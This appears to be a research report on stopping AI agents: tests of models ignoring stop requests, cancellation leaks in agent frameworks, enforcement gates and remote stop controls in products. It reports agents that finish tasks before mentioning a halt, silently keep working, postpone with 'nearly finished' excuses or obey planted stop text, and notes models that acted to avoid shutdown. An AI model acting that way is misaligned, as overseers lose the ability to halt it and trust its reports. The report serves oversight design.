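In the first experiment, the two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt, which was roughly the rest of the job. Sending the halt as a message led them to mention it but not to stop. They tended to finish the check, write the summary and only then report that someone had asked them to halt.

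Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its trials, even though the halt came by the route that the OpenAI models had overlooked. It completed the whole check in all ten trials where no halt was sent, so it wasn't just finishing early.

With 20 trials, these rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini runs from 56% to 94%, and the one for GPT-4o mini in the later experiment extends up to 17%. All three models are also old now. The test counts an agent as failing if it runs two harmless commands before reporting the halt, although it may only have been wrapping up. But if those commands had deleted files, the harm would have been the same whether the agent was wrapping up or ignoring the order.

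The same models responded differently when a notice told them, before they began, to stay off the server. GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11. Gemini was therefore the least compliant of the three here, although it had been the most compliant when told to stop partway through. Munirathinam suggests that a task already under way competes with the order to stop. The job was also different, a single check of disk space, but a developer can't assume that a model that obeys a "keep out" notice will also obey a halt.

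Asking agents to slow down had no measurable effect. However, the disk check usually took about one command, which left little to slow.

### Tests on newer models

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off recordings of agents doing software work partway through, added a request to stop, and recorded how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models and six different requests.

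In the main tests, the models had instructions on how to stop, postpone stopping or refuse. They could also ask the harness to check a digital signature to confirm that the stop request came from their operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line jobs. In sessions recorded from real developers, the figure was 1.4%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

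These results are far better than Munirathinam's, but few agents come with such a protocol. Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check or any mention of a trusted operator. In a third set of tests, they planted a stop request in files and query results the agent read. Stopping was the wrong response in these tests, because it would let anyone who could edit a file halt the agent. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

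| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

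Without the signature check, models that stopped readily for real requests tended to stop for planted ones too. Fable 5 and Qwen almost never stopped for a planted request but often did not stop for a real one. DeepSeek came closest to avoiding both errors. The signature check may not explain all of the difference between the second and third columns, because removing the protocol also removed a reminder that the operator had signed the request.

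*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates the question of who may stop a system from the technical means of stopping it. An agent that obeys any official-looking text can be stopped, but nothing limits who can stop it.

Without the protocol, 77% of failures were silent, meaning the agent kept working without refusing or postponing the stop. A supervisor waiting for a reply such as "I can't stop now" would miss these cases.

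The wording of the request also made a large difference. On Terminal-Bench without the protocol, "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task" failed 23.7% of the time. A notice that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt failed only 3.1% of the time. The least effective request was a notice that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and must terminate immediately. It failed 31.1% of the time, partly because some models treated it as a deadline. Kimi K3 responded to one such notice by writing that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

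Someone who can reach the agent only through a text box should therefore say plainly that a person is ordering it to stop, and leave out anything that sounds like a time limit. But the planted requests used the same emergency wording, so an attacker can copy it.

Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons agents gave for not stopping in the main tests. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%). On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in about half the responses, and in 14.4% they said the work was nearly finished. Even after verifying the signature on one request, Kimi K3 postponed stopping because it had completed a fix but not submitted it. Some failures were less serious than they look, because in 18.5% of those in the developers' sessions the agent accepted the order but answered with the command for postponing.

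In a smaller test on SWE-bench, 19 models received the plain request "Stop now, please" without the protocol. Fifteen stopped in at least 90% of cases. Anthropic's Opus 5 always stopped, but its Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of cases. A typed request to stop can therefore become much less reliable when a product switches models, even if nothing changes on the screen.

The developers' sessions most resemble a message sent from a phone, because the request arrived as the next user message. They were also harder to recognize as tests than the benchmark sessions. Judge models rated their likelihood of being tests at 0.79 on average, about the same as transcripts of ordinary use, which scored 0.81. The benchmark sessions scored about 0.95 or higher, so models might have behaved differently there because they recognized a test.

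Biyani and colleagues replayed recordings instead of interrupting live agents. The harness blocked any commands the models tried to run, so the results don't show how much an agent would have done before stopping or whether a second message would have worked. All the tasks involved software, so the rates could differ for an agent handling email.

### Halting and changing course

Adapting to a new instruction differs from obeying a halt because the agent has to keep working, towards a different goal. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents adapt, using 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Each agent started with an incomplete or mistaken request. About 60% of the way through, the user sent a message that added a detail, corrected an error or withdrew a condition.

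When the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44%, and Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, completed about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. Opus completed only 13% of the same tasks without the added detail, so it was using the information. When the message corrected an error, most models completed almost no tasks without the correction, while Opus completed more than half within about 15 actions of receiving it.

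The failures don't show that agents ignored the user, because many of these tasks are hard even without an interruption, and a model that is generally better at using websites will score higher. In one example that does show a failure to adapt, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user added that the trip began at Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. In a failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the form, and so report times for the wrong route. As with GPT-4o's reports of a halt it had not obeyed, the acknowledgment was not evidence that the agent had changed what it was doing.

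A good score on this benchmark is little evidence that an agent will halt when told to. Even when the user withdrew a condition, the agent still had a task to complete, so an agent that stopped as soon as it heard from the user would have failed. The difference between changing a task and halting also matters when a supervisor tells an email agent to keep archiving but stop deleting. The agent has to drop one part of its plan and carry on with the rest, which is harder to check than a complete halt.

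In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first released in 2025, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models earlier, while they were still reasoning about a single problem. They used mathematics and programming questions and interrupted the models 10% to 90% of the way through their reasoning. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, because commercial services don't let outsiders intervene while a model is reasoning.

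In one test, Wu and colleagues closed the model's reasoning section and made it answer at once. When they interrupted early, some answers were up to ten times longer than usual because the model kept reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in code comments. In another test, they asked the model to hurry. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on harder problems, largely because some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, which the researchers call "panic".

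Accuracy fell most when the researchers changed the problem itself, by up to 60% if the change came late. In roughly 80% of the errors after changes made 30% of the way through, the model doubted the correction and did not use it. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice to confirm that the update came from the user solved this on the easier mathematics problems but not on the hardest ones. Doubt about a message's source interfered with corrections here, as it did with stop requests in Biyani's tests.

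None of these models was running tools, and the researchers wanted an answer rather than silence, so this is not evidence that models resist halting. It does suggest that an agent told to "wrap up quickly" may do its last step badly, and that step could be the most important one.

### Asking or enforcing

Munirathinam also tested a harness that enforced the halt. It scanned every tool result for the halt notice and, if it found one, ended the loop before calling the model again. On a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs with no further tool calls. When the harness left the decision to the model, only 28 of 120 runs (23%) stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. The other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs.

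The perfect score is not very surprising, because the harness could not call the model again once it had ended the loop. The test shows that the mechanism worked with six real models but, as Munirathinam acknowledges, it does not show that the models behaved well. The result still matters because a supervisor needs a halt that does not depend on the model's cooperation, especially since some models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests.

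The best argument for asking an agent to stop is that the model may be able to identify which steps belong together. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, with one call to copy each record and another to delete the original. A harness that ends the loop between the two calls leaves the record in both places. A cooperative agent could delete the original, note which record comes next and stop. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt notices allows this. Under the standard, an agent may complete the smallest step that leaves things safe, but it may not treat unfinished work as a reason to continue.

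But the model then decides how large that step is. Agents in Biyani's tests often gave "nearly finished" as an excuse, and an agent could say this with 200 records left as easily as with one. Asking an agent to stop and forcing it only if that fails also takes extra time, because someone has to notice the failure. At the 1.4% rate from the developers' sessions, about one halt in 70 would need to be forced, and probably more without the protocol.

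A harness can get most of the benefit of an agent's cooperation without depending on it. It can block new tool calls immediately, then call the model once more with every tool switched off and ask for a report. The report may be wrong, but the model can't delete anything by writing it. A developer can combine steps that belong together into one tool, so that the harness never stops the agent between them. Alternatively, the harness can allow a few cleanup tools for a short time. During a ten-second grace period, an agent that is deleting three emails a second could delete 30 more if every tool stayed available, but none if the delete tool were not among those allowed.

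Telling the model about the halt is still useful when the harness cancels only one action. The system in *Agentao* (2026) cancels the tool call, where the tool supports this, and then gives the model a result with an instruction not to retry the action by other means. When the user presses Esc, the coding agents Kiro and Claude Code also cancel the current operation first and then send any waiting message. This suits a correction better than a complete halt.

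A system that enforces stop orders still needs a rule for who may give them. A fixed line of text in tool output triggered Munirathinam's harness, so anyone who could put that line where the agent would read it could halt the run. The harness made no false stops in 60 control runs, but none of those runs contained a planted notice. A remote supervisor's stop order should therefore reach the harness through a signed-in app or a verified chat account, not through material the agent reads. Even then, a command that has already started may keep running after the agent's loop ends.

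## Does a stop command halt work already under way?

Munirathinam's harness enforced its halts between tool calls, when no command was running. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested the harder case of halting a running command, using a private harness that Joshi had built. The test sent Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for interrupting a program, four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command finished and had its effect.

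Someone reading that report on a phone would have thought the danger was over. Three runs of one program can't show how common this fault is, but a larger set of tests found it in software that many agents share.

### What a stop should guarantee

Many developers build agents on a framework, a software library that supplies the loop along with functions for requesting approval, canceling a run and setting a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions really hold back effects in six frameworks. Khan started from four conditions that a person using them would expect:

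- While a run waits for a person's decision, none of the effects under that person's control happen.
- A rejected effect never happens.
- When a run resumes, no effect happens twice.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, the run has no further effects.

An effect has happened once the tool can no longer undo it, for example when it hands over an email for delivery. A canceled tool may keep computing without breaking the last condition, as long as it changes nothing outside itself.

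The vendors do not formally promise to meet these conditions. Khan infers them from the functions' names and from documentation. For example, the documentation for LangGraph, a widely used framework, describes pausing the whole workflow. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch with what people expect and leaves the developers to say which are bugs.

Each test program was as small as possible, with one control and a log entry as the effect. The tests used no language model, so a failure could come only from the framework.

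### Four ways effects slip through

Suppose a support agent requests two actions at once, a refund that needs the owner's approval and an email telling the customer about it. Frameworks run independent actions in parallel to save time, and an approval request suspends only the branch of work that made it. The email therefore goes out while the refund waits for approval. If the owner then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told that it is coming.

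A faster answer would not stop the email, because it leaves before the framework returns control to the app that shows the approval request. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action took effect during the pause every time. In another test, the action was a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

Khan's tests placed the approval request and the effect on separate branches, so they don't show a framework carrying out the very action that is awaiting a decision. A developer might also point out that nobody required approval for the email. The leak is a problem for people who think a pause covers the whole run, which is an easy mistake for a supervisor whose phone shows only "Waiting for approval".

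Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find which effects leak through a pause. Each workflow had three to eight steps and one approval request. LangGraph works in rounds, and the steps within a round run in parallel. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in a later round happened during it, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the decision. A developer could therefore avoid the leak in LangGraph by giving the approval request its own round.

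Resuming a paused run can repeat an action the agent has already taken. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and then, in the same step, asks the owner whether to ship the order. When the owner approves, LangGraph runs the step again from the beginning and charges the card a second time. LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior, and developers can prevent the second charge by moving the charge to an earlier step.

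Cancellation often fails when a tool runs on a worker thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the main one. If the owner cancels while an agent is uploading a confidential file this way, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread finishes the upload a few seconds later.

A time limit can fail in the same way. If a payment tool has a limit of 30 seconds and the bank takes 35, the framework may report a timeout while the payment is still going through. An owner who sees the report and tries again pays twice.

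The table shows which frameworks let a tool's effect happen despite the stop command. "Thread" means the tool ran on a worker thread, and "async" means it ran in the main thread and let other tasks run whenever it had to wait.

| Framework | During an approval pause | Again on resume | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Thread: yes. Async: no | Yes |
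| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Thread: yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Thread: yes. Async: no | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Thread: yes. Async: no | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Thread: yes | The report came late, after the effect |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Async: yes | Yes |

The three frameworks that did not repeat an effect keep a record of completed work and check it when they resume. CrewAI reported its timeout only after the work had finished, so the calling program waited past the deadline and the effect happened anyway. OpenAI's framework raises an error if a developer sets a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but alerts the developer before anyone relies on the limit. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding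 program.

### How often agents trigger the parallel leak

Khan next connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tended to produce parallel requests. An effect happened during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This occurred in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. GPT-4o's results were similar on other frameworks, with effects during the pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 on LangGraph.js.

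Whenever a model requested the actions together, the effect happened during the pause. This was almost inevitable because Khan's workflow always put the effect on a branch parallel to the approval request. The experiment is best read as measuring how often these models request actions in parallel on tasks that encourage it.

On ordinary tasks, the models rarely combined an action needing approval with other requests. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude at work on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service that other researchers wrote. None of the models' 71 batches of requests that included an action needing approval also contained a harmless lookup, the combination in the live experiment. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time.

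That habit offers limited protection. When Khan asked GPT-4o for two separate actions, such as deploying software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't unusual, since the reference solutions to 60 of τ-bench's 165 tasks require at least two changes. Most of these models are also old, and newer ones may work in parallel more or less often.

Khan found 13 user reports of related problems in the public bug trackers of three frameworks, including one about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user had canceled it. None of the reports describes an action that took effect while the user was still deciding. This may be rare in practice, or people may blame the tool when it happens.

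### Why cancellation depends on the code that is running

When a task still has effects after it is canceled, the cause is usually that canceling a task in most programming languages only sends it a request, which the task's own code has to act on. Programmers call this cooperative cancellation.

A canceled task in Python receives an error "at the next opportunity", according to *Coroutines and Tasks*, part of the language's official documentation. In practice, this is the next time the task waits for something, such as a reply from a website. The code can catch the error to close its files and do other cleanup, or it can ignore the error. A developer can also shield a piece of work from cancellation.

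A worker thread doesn't receive the error. AnyIO's guide for Python programmers, *Cancellation and timeouts*, explains that nothing can forcibly kill a thread, so it stops early only if the code running in it cooperates. A thread shares memory with the rest of the program, and killing it halfway through a change could corrupt data that other threads need. A program can stop waiting for the thread, but AnyIO's *Working with threads* warns that the thread will keep running and the program will ignore its result. An email tool's result is a line of text confirming delivery, so the email can still go out even if the program ignores that result.

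Programs often keep a pool of threads and hand them jobs from a queue. Canceling the queue removes the jobs that have not started, but according to Python's documentation, running jobs continue and the program will not exit until they finish. Similarly, Joshi's harness stayed open for about 30 seconds after Ctrl-C, until the running command ended.

In Node, the system that LangGraph.js runs on, canceling sends an abort signal, which stops code only if the code checks for it. Khan found that an async tool that stopped cleanly in Python still took effect after cancellation in Node, even though LangGraph.js had acknowledged the abort. A company that moved its agent from Python to Node could therefore break its stop button even if the agent's tasks stayed the same.

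Temporal, a system for long jobs that have to survive crashes, has the same limits across several machines. It divides outside work into activities, which run on worker machines. An activity can regularly send a message, called a heartbeat, to report that it is still running, and any cancellation request arrives in the reply. An activity that sends no heartbeats cannot receive the request, according to Temporal's *Cancellation*. In Khan's tests, an activity without heartbeats still had its effect after the cancellation, while the same activity with heartbeats stopped in time.

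The interval between heartbeats adds to the wait for the next check. The sample program in Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* sends a heartbeat after every 100 lines of a file, so it could process almost 100 more lines after someone cancels. Sending heartbeats more often does not always help. In an older forum thread, *Problems cancelling a running activity from parent workflow*, the user stuartccng reported sending one every two seconds but receiving the cancellation only around the 16-second mark. The reply confirmed that Temporal worked this way at the time.

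An early confirmation can hide such a delay. Temporal returns "OK" when it accepts a cancellation request, before the running work has received it, according to a reply in the forum thread *When a Workflow is cancelled, how is the ongoing execution handled?*

A cancellation may not stop everything an activity has started, even if the activity receives it. In another thread, *How Do I Terminate All Tasks in an Activity?*, a user canceled a job and found that its script was still running on a remote host. Temporal had notified the activity, but only the user's own code could end the script. AWS's *Cancelling activity tasks in Amazon SWF* describes the same arrangement in Amazon's workflow service, which never forcibly interrupts a running task and leaves the user's code to stop it.

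Cooperative cancellation lets code finish writing a record or release a lock before it stops. But a remote supervisor's cancel command works only if the tool's programmer made the tool respond to cancellation, and the programmer may have written it years earlier without agents in mind.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework can prevent the parallel leak in only two ways. It can make every other action wait while one needs approval, which slows the agent down, or it can check each action just before it takes effect. Khan's SoundGate runs this check in a separate program, so it works even when the framework has lost control of a thread.

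Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it sends the gate three pieces of information: which run it belongs to, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has canceled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses it.
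4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action, and the tool carries it out.

In the refund example, the developer would mark both the refund and the email as needing approval, and the gate would hold them. If the owner canceled while a worker thread was preparing an upload, the thread would keep running, but the gate would block the upload when the thread tried to start it.

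The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats a step. "Refund for order 1042" works because a second attempt produces the same key. If the framework generated a new key for every attempt, the gate would not detect the duplicate and would release both refunds. If two different refunds shared a key within a run, the gate would wrongly refuse the second one, though that error would at least be visible.

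Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, and none leaked. The gate also blocked the other failures in all the frameworks that had them. In a small check on τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Saving every decision to disk, so that cancellations survive a crash, raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. These delays are negligible for an agent that takes seconds to choose an action.

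The larger burden is finding every tool that can have an effect. The code that connects a tool to the gate is only 22 lines of Python, but the guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the gate. A forgotten tool can still act after a cancellation. An agent with shell access is especially hard to cover because the model can write a new command at any time.

Khan's remedy is to let the operating system enforce the rule. On Linux, an administrator can allow a tool's process to connect only to the gate, so a tool the developer forgot will fail with an error instead of acting unnoticed. The tools in Khan's tests of this arrangement did not need to reach a real service. A real email tool would, so the gate or another program would have to relay its traffic.

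A network rule also does not protect local files. Khan used other Linux features to restrict where a tool can write, but did not build an equivalent for other operating systems. Someone like Summer Yue, whose agent ran on a Mac mini, could not use this part of the design as it stands.

The gate cannot recall an action it has released, and reversing a completed effect is a separate problem. The gate treats each stage of a longer transaction as a separate action. If a payment service first reserves money and then collects it, canceling between the two stages prevents the collection but leaves the money reserved. If the gate goes down, every tool connected to it has to wait. Waiting is the safer failure for payments, but the agent now depends on one more program running.

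### Stronger stops and what survives them

If canceling doesn't work, a person can use stronger methods on the computer, its network connection or the agent's accounts. Suppose an agent on a home computer is clearing out a mailbox. It has started a shell command, given part of the job to a subagent on a cloud machine, and asked the mail provider to delete a large folder. The computer's operating system is also scheduled to start the agent again tonight. The table shows how each method, used alone, would affect this work.

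| | Cancel | Terminate signal | Forced kill | Network cut at home | Revoked mail access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | May continue | May continue | May continue | Continues offline | Continues, but loses the mailbox |
| Cloud subagent | Depends on the harness | Depends on the harness | Continues | Continues | Continues, but loses the mailbox |
| Folder deletion at the provider | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Probably continues |
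| Tonight's run | Starts | Starts | Starts | Starts offline | Starts without the mailbox |
| Access token for the mailbox | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid | May work until it expires |

A good harness passes a cancellation on to its subagents. Joshi's harness did this in tests, but Khan found complaints from users of other software that a cancellation had not reached the deepest active agent. An approval request can also stay on the screen after a cancellation. Joshi warns that tapping "Allow" at that point may still run the action, so the harness should withdraw all open requests.

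An operating system can send a process a **terminate signal**, called SIGTERM on Linux and macOS, to request that it end. The program can save its work and exit, but it can also ignore the signal. Ctrl-C sends a similar signal. After the Ctrl-C in Joshi's test, the harness exited with code 0, which by convention means success. A monitoring program that relied on this code would have recorded a normal finish.

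A forced kill, such as the signal SIGKILL, ends a process without giving it a chance to respond. Temporal can either cancel or terminate a job, and its documentation compares canceling to SIGTERM and terminating to killing a process. Temporal recommends terminating a job only when it is stuck, because a terminated job's code cannot clean up.

When Joshi force-killed the harness in the middle of a 30-second command, the command ended too in all three runs, whereas Ctrl-C had failed to stop it. This result depends on how a harness starts its tools, because killing a process does not automatically kill the processes it has started. Joshi saw commands in other harnesses keep running after the harness crashed. Even with Joshi's own harness, 15 of 88 runs had some tool processes still running one second after the harness exited.

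A harness can put its tools in a process group, which the operating system can kill all at once, but a command can leave the group. Shutting down the whole virtual machine is more thorough because it ends every process inside.

A killed harness can't send a stop command to a subagent on another machine. It is therefore better to cancel first, give the harness a few seconds to forward the command, and then kill whatever is still running, although deletions may continue during those seconds.

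Restarting the harness can also lead to more work after a stop. One of the harnesses Joshi tested saves queued messages with the chat, so an instruction sent before the kill could start a new run after the restart. The operating system will start tonight's scheduled run even if no part of the agent is running at the time, so the owner has to delete or disable the schedule to prevent it.

Disconnecting the home computer from the network prevents its programs from sending new requests to the mail provider. If the model runs on a company's servers, the harness can't reach it either, so the agent chooses no further actions. But a command that is already deleting local files can keep running, because it needs neither the model nor the network. Disconnecting the computer can also lock out the remote supervisor, whose phone was reaching it over the same connection. A firewall rule that blocks only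 the agent's traffic would avoid this, but someone has to set it up beforehand.

Revoking the agent's credentials works wherever the agent is running, including on the cloud machine, but it may not work immediately. Many services issue an access token, which the agent sends with every request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the agent's access normally disables the refresh token. The current access token may keep working until it expires, because some services check only that it is genuine and unexpired, not whether it has been revoked.

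Suppose the agent receives a one-hour access token at 2:00, and the owner revokes its access at 2:22. If the mail provider checks for revoked tokens on every request, the next deletion fails. If it checks only the expiry time, the agent can continue until 3:00. It could delete another 6,840 emails in those 38 minutes at a rate of three a second.

If tokens lasted five minutes, the agent would have received its latest one at 2:20, and that token would expire at 2:25. The agent could still delete 540 emails after the revocation. The harness would have to renew its token 12 times an hour, and a short login service outage could interrupt legitimate work.

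If the owner also killed the harness and its tools at 2:23, the home computer would delete only 180 emails after the revocation, even with the one-hour token. But if the subagent had a copy of that token, it could keep deleting mail until 3:00. The owner needs both measures because a kill ends processes on only one machine and a revocation takes time to disable every copy of the credential.

Neither would necessarily stop the folder deletion that the mail provider had already accepted. A service typically checks the token when it receives a request and doesn't check it again while carrying out the work. To stop the deletion, the owner would have to sign in to the provider directly and cancel it, if the provider allows that. If many jobs were running, the owner would also need to know which one the agent had started. A harness can help by saving the identifier of every job it submits somewhere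 the owner can still read it after the kill.

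## What can an absent user do in current agent products?

An agent's owner can rarely build the gates, process groups and job records that make a stop reliable. Away from the computer, they have only the controls that the product's maker put on a phone or a web page. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of those controls. It was published in February 2026 and describes 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025.

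### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates. They kept general-purpose agents that people could use without programming skills, if the agents had attracted wide public interest or came from a major developer. This excluded tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but not Claude Code, which people can also use for other work. Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat assistants with tools, 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents, and five operate a browser, phone or computer on the user's behalf.

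For each agent, the researchers recorded 45 facts, including any emergency stop. They took the facts from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and where possible they opened accounts to look at the interfaces. They did not test how the agents behaved. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The index can therefore show which makers describe a stop control, but not whether the control works. Khan's tests of six frameworks suggest how wide the gap between documented and working controls could be. A product may also have a good stop button that its documentation never mentions, which makes the button hard to find for someone searching on a phone.

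Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Of the other ten, Staufer and colleagues single out four that carry out tasks autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

n8n, IBM's watsonx and Microsoft's Copilot Studio also belong to a group of six business platforms whose agents can do a whole job without human involvement. An event such as a new email or a database change starts the agent. Because no person starts the run, nobody has the agent's window open at that moment. A supervisor who hears of a problem must first find out which agent is responsible and where its controls are. For watsonx and n8n, the public documentation would not have led the supervisor to a way to stop the agent.

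HubSpot's Breeze relies more on approval. By default its agents ask before they act, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without asking. They mostly handle a company's own databases. Staufer and colleagues think this limits the harm they can do outside the company, but the customer records in those databases would still be at risk.

On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop all of them or withdraw the whole deployment. Suppose a company runs eight agents and one begins sending refunds to the wrong customers. Stopping it also stops the seven that answer questions and track deliveries. The manager may spend ten minutes deciding whether stopping the refunds is worth that disruption. At two refunds a minute, 20 more would go out in that time. If each agent could be stopped separately, the manager could stop the refunds without interrupting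 the other work and would have no reason to hesitate.

Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use, gave the user no easy way to intervene or redirect them between the request and the result. The user could presumably close the browser, but only while at the computer.

Four agents in the index ask for approval only at high-risk steps, such as signing in or paying. This may protect an absent user's bank account better than a stop button would. But it covers only the actions the developer classed as risky, and deleting mail may not be one of them. Five agents offer a "watch mode" for following critical actions live, which helps only if the user is watching.

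The records that agents keep also vary. Ten of the 30 agents show a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor an individual run. A company that cannot do so might learn of a bad run from its own customers.

If every other control fails, an outside service can still refuse the agent's requests, but only if it can tell them apart from the owner's. Seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that a website can check. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent goes further and attaches a digital signature to each request. Six agents send requests that look like those of a person using Chrome at home. A shop trying to refuse such an agent's runaway orders while still serving its owner would have little information to tell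 the two apart.

### Six products in 2026

The index predates the personal agents of 2026. The table covers six newer or updated products and features. The Claude Code entry is based on Anthropic's guide to Remote Control as of late November 2026, and the Copilot entry on GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (May 2026). The entry on Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, comes mainly from OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, as of early December. The other OpenAI entries come from two news reports in The Decoder, *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* and *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. The OpenClaw entry is based on its manual.

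| Product | Where the agent runs | Where a person can step in | Controls | What a halt covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Remote Control | The user's computer | Claude phone app or a browser | Stop a background task, exit, answer permission requests | The chosen task, or the session |
| Copilot CLI with remote control | The user's computer | GitHub's phone app or website | Stop, steer, approve or deny | The session |
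| OpenAI's Dots | A cloud computer of its own | ChatGPT; messages also by text, Slack and Teams | Pause, redirect, approve purchases | The dot |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | OpenAI's servers | The "Scheduled" page in ChatGPT | Pause, edit or delete | The chosen task's schedule |
| OpenAI workspace agents | OpenAI's servers | ChatGPT or Slack; a monitoring interface for the company | Pause, require approval | The agent |
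| OpenClaw | The user's computer | A connected chat app or the web console | Cancel | The run, its subagents and queued messages, but not always background processes |

All six products give the user some way to halt the agent or its next run without going to the machine. They differ more in what the user must set up beforehand and what the user can find out afterwards.

### Agents on the user's own computer

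Remote Control connects a phone or browser to a Claude Code session that keeps running on the user's computer. The user has to turn it on before leaving, either with a command or through a setting that connects every new session. On company plans, an account owner must first enable the feature. It is not available to people who use an API key instead of a subscription, or who access the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Someone who leaves without it needs another connection they set up in advance, such as SSH, which opens a terminal on the machine from elsewhere.

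Commands from the phone go to Anthropic's servers, and the computer collects them from there. A stop command can therefore get stuck at the phone, at the servers or at the computer's own connection. A break at the computer's end is the least dangerous, because it also cuts the agent off from its model. If the phone loses its signal, the agent carries on. The user can't tell from the warning "Remote Control disconnected" which of the two has happened. Anthropic says the message means only that contact was lost, and doesn't indicate whether Claude or one of its subagents is still working.

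While the connection holds, the phone's session list shows a local session with a computer icon, and a green dot when it is online, which helps the user tell it apart from a cloud session. The phone also lists the subagents and workflows running in the background, and the user can stop one without stopping the others.

If the project uses git, a program that records versions of files, the phone can also list what the agent has changed. On the project's default branch, which usually holds the main version, the list includes only uncommitted changes, meaning those not yet saved as a new version. If the agent commits its own work, those changes would drop off the list, so an empty list there does not prove that the agent changed nothing.

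When Claude Code compacts a conversation, the user's phone shows the progress and then marks where the compaction occurred. Such a marker might have prompted Summer Yue to repeat her instruction to wait.

Some controls work only at the keyboard. For example, a line typed there that starts with an exclamation mark runs as a shell command, which a user could use to end a stray process. The same line typed on a phone goes to the model as a message, so a stop the user meant to send out-of-band is sent in-band.

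The "/exit" command works from the phone, but it ends the Claude Code process, and the session then stays offline until someone starts it again at the computer. The command is therefore acceptable when the whole job was a mistake, but too drastic for an error as small as a wrong file name.

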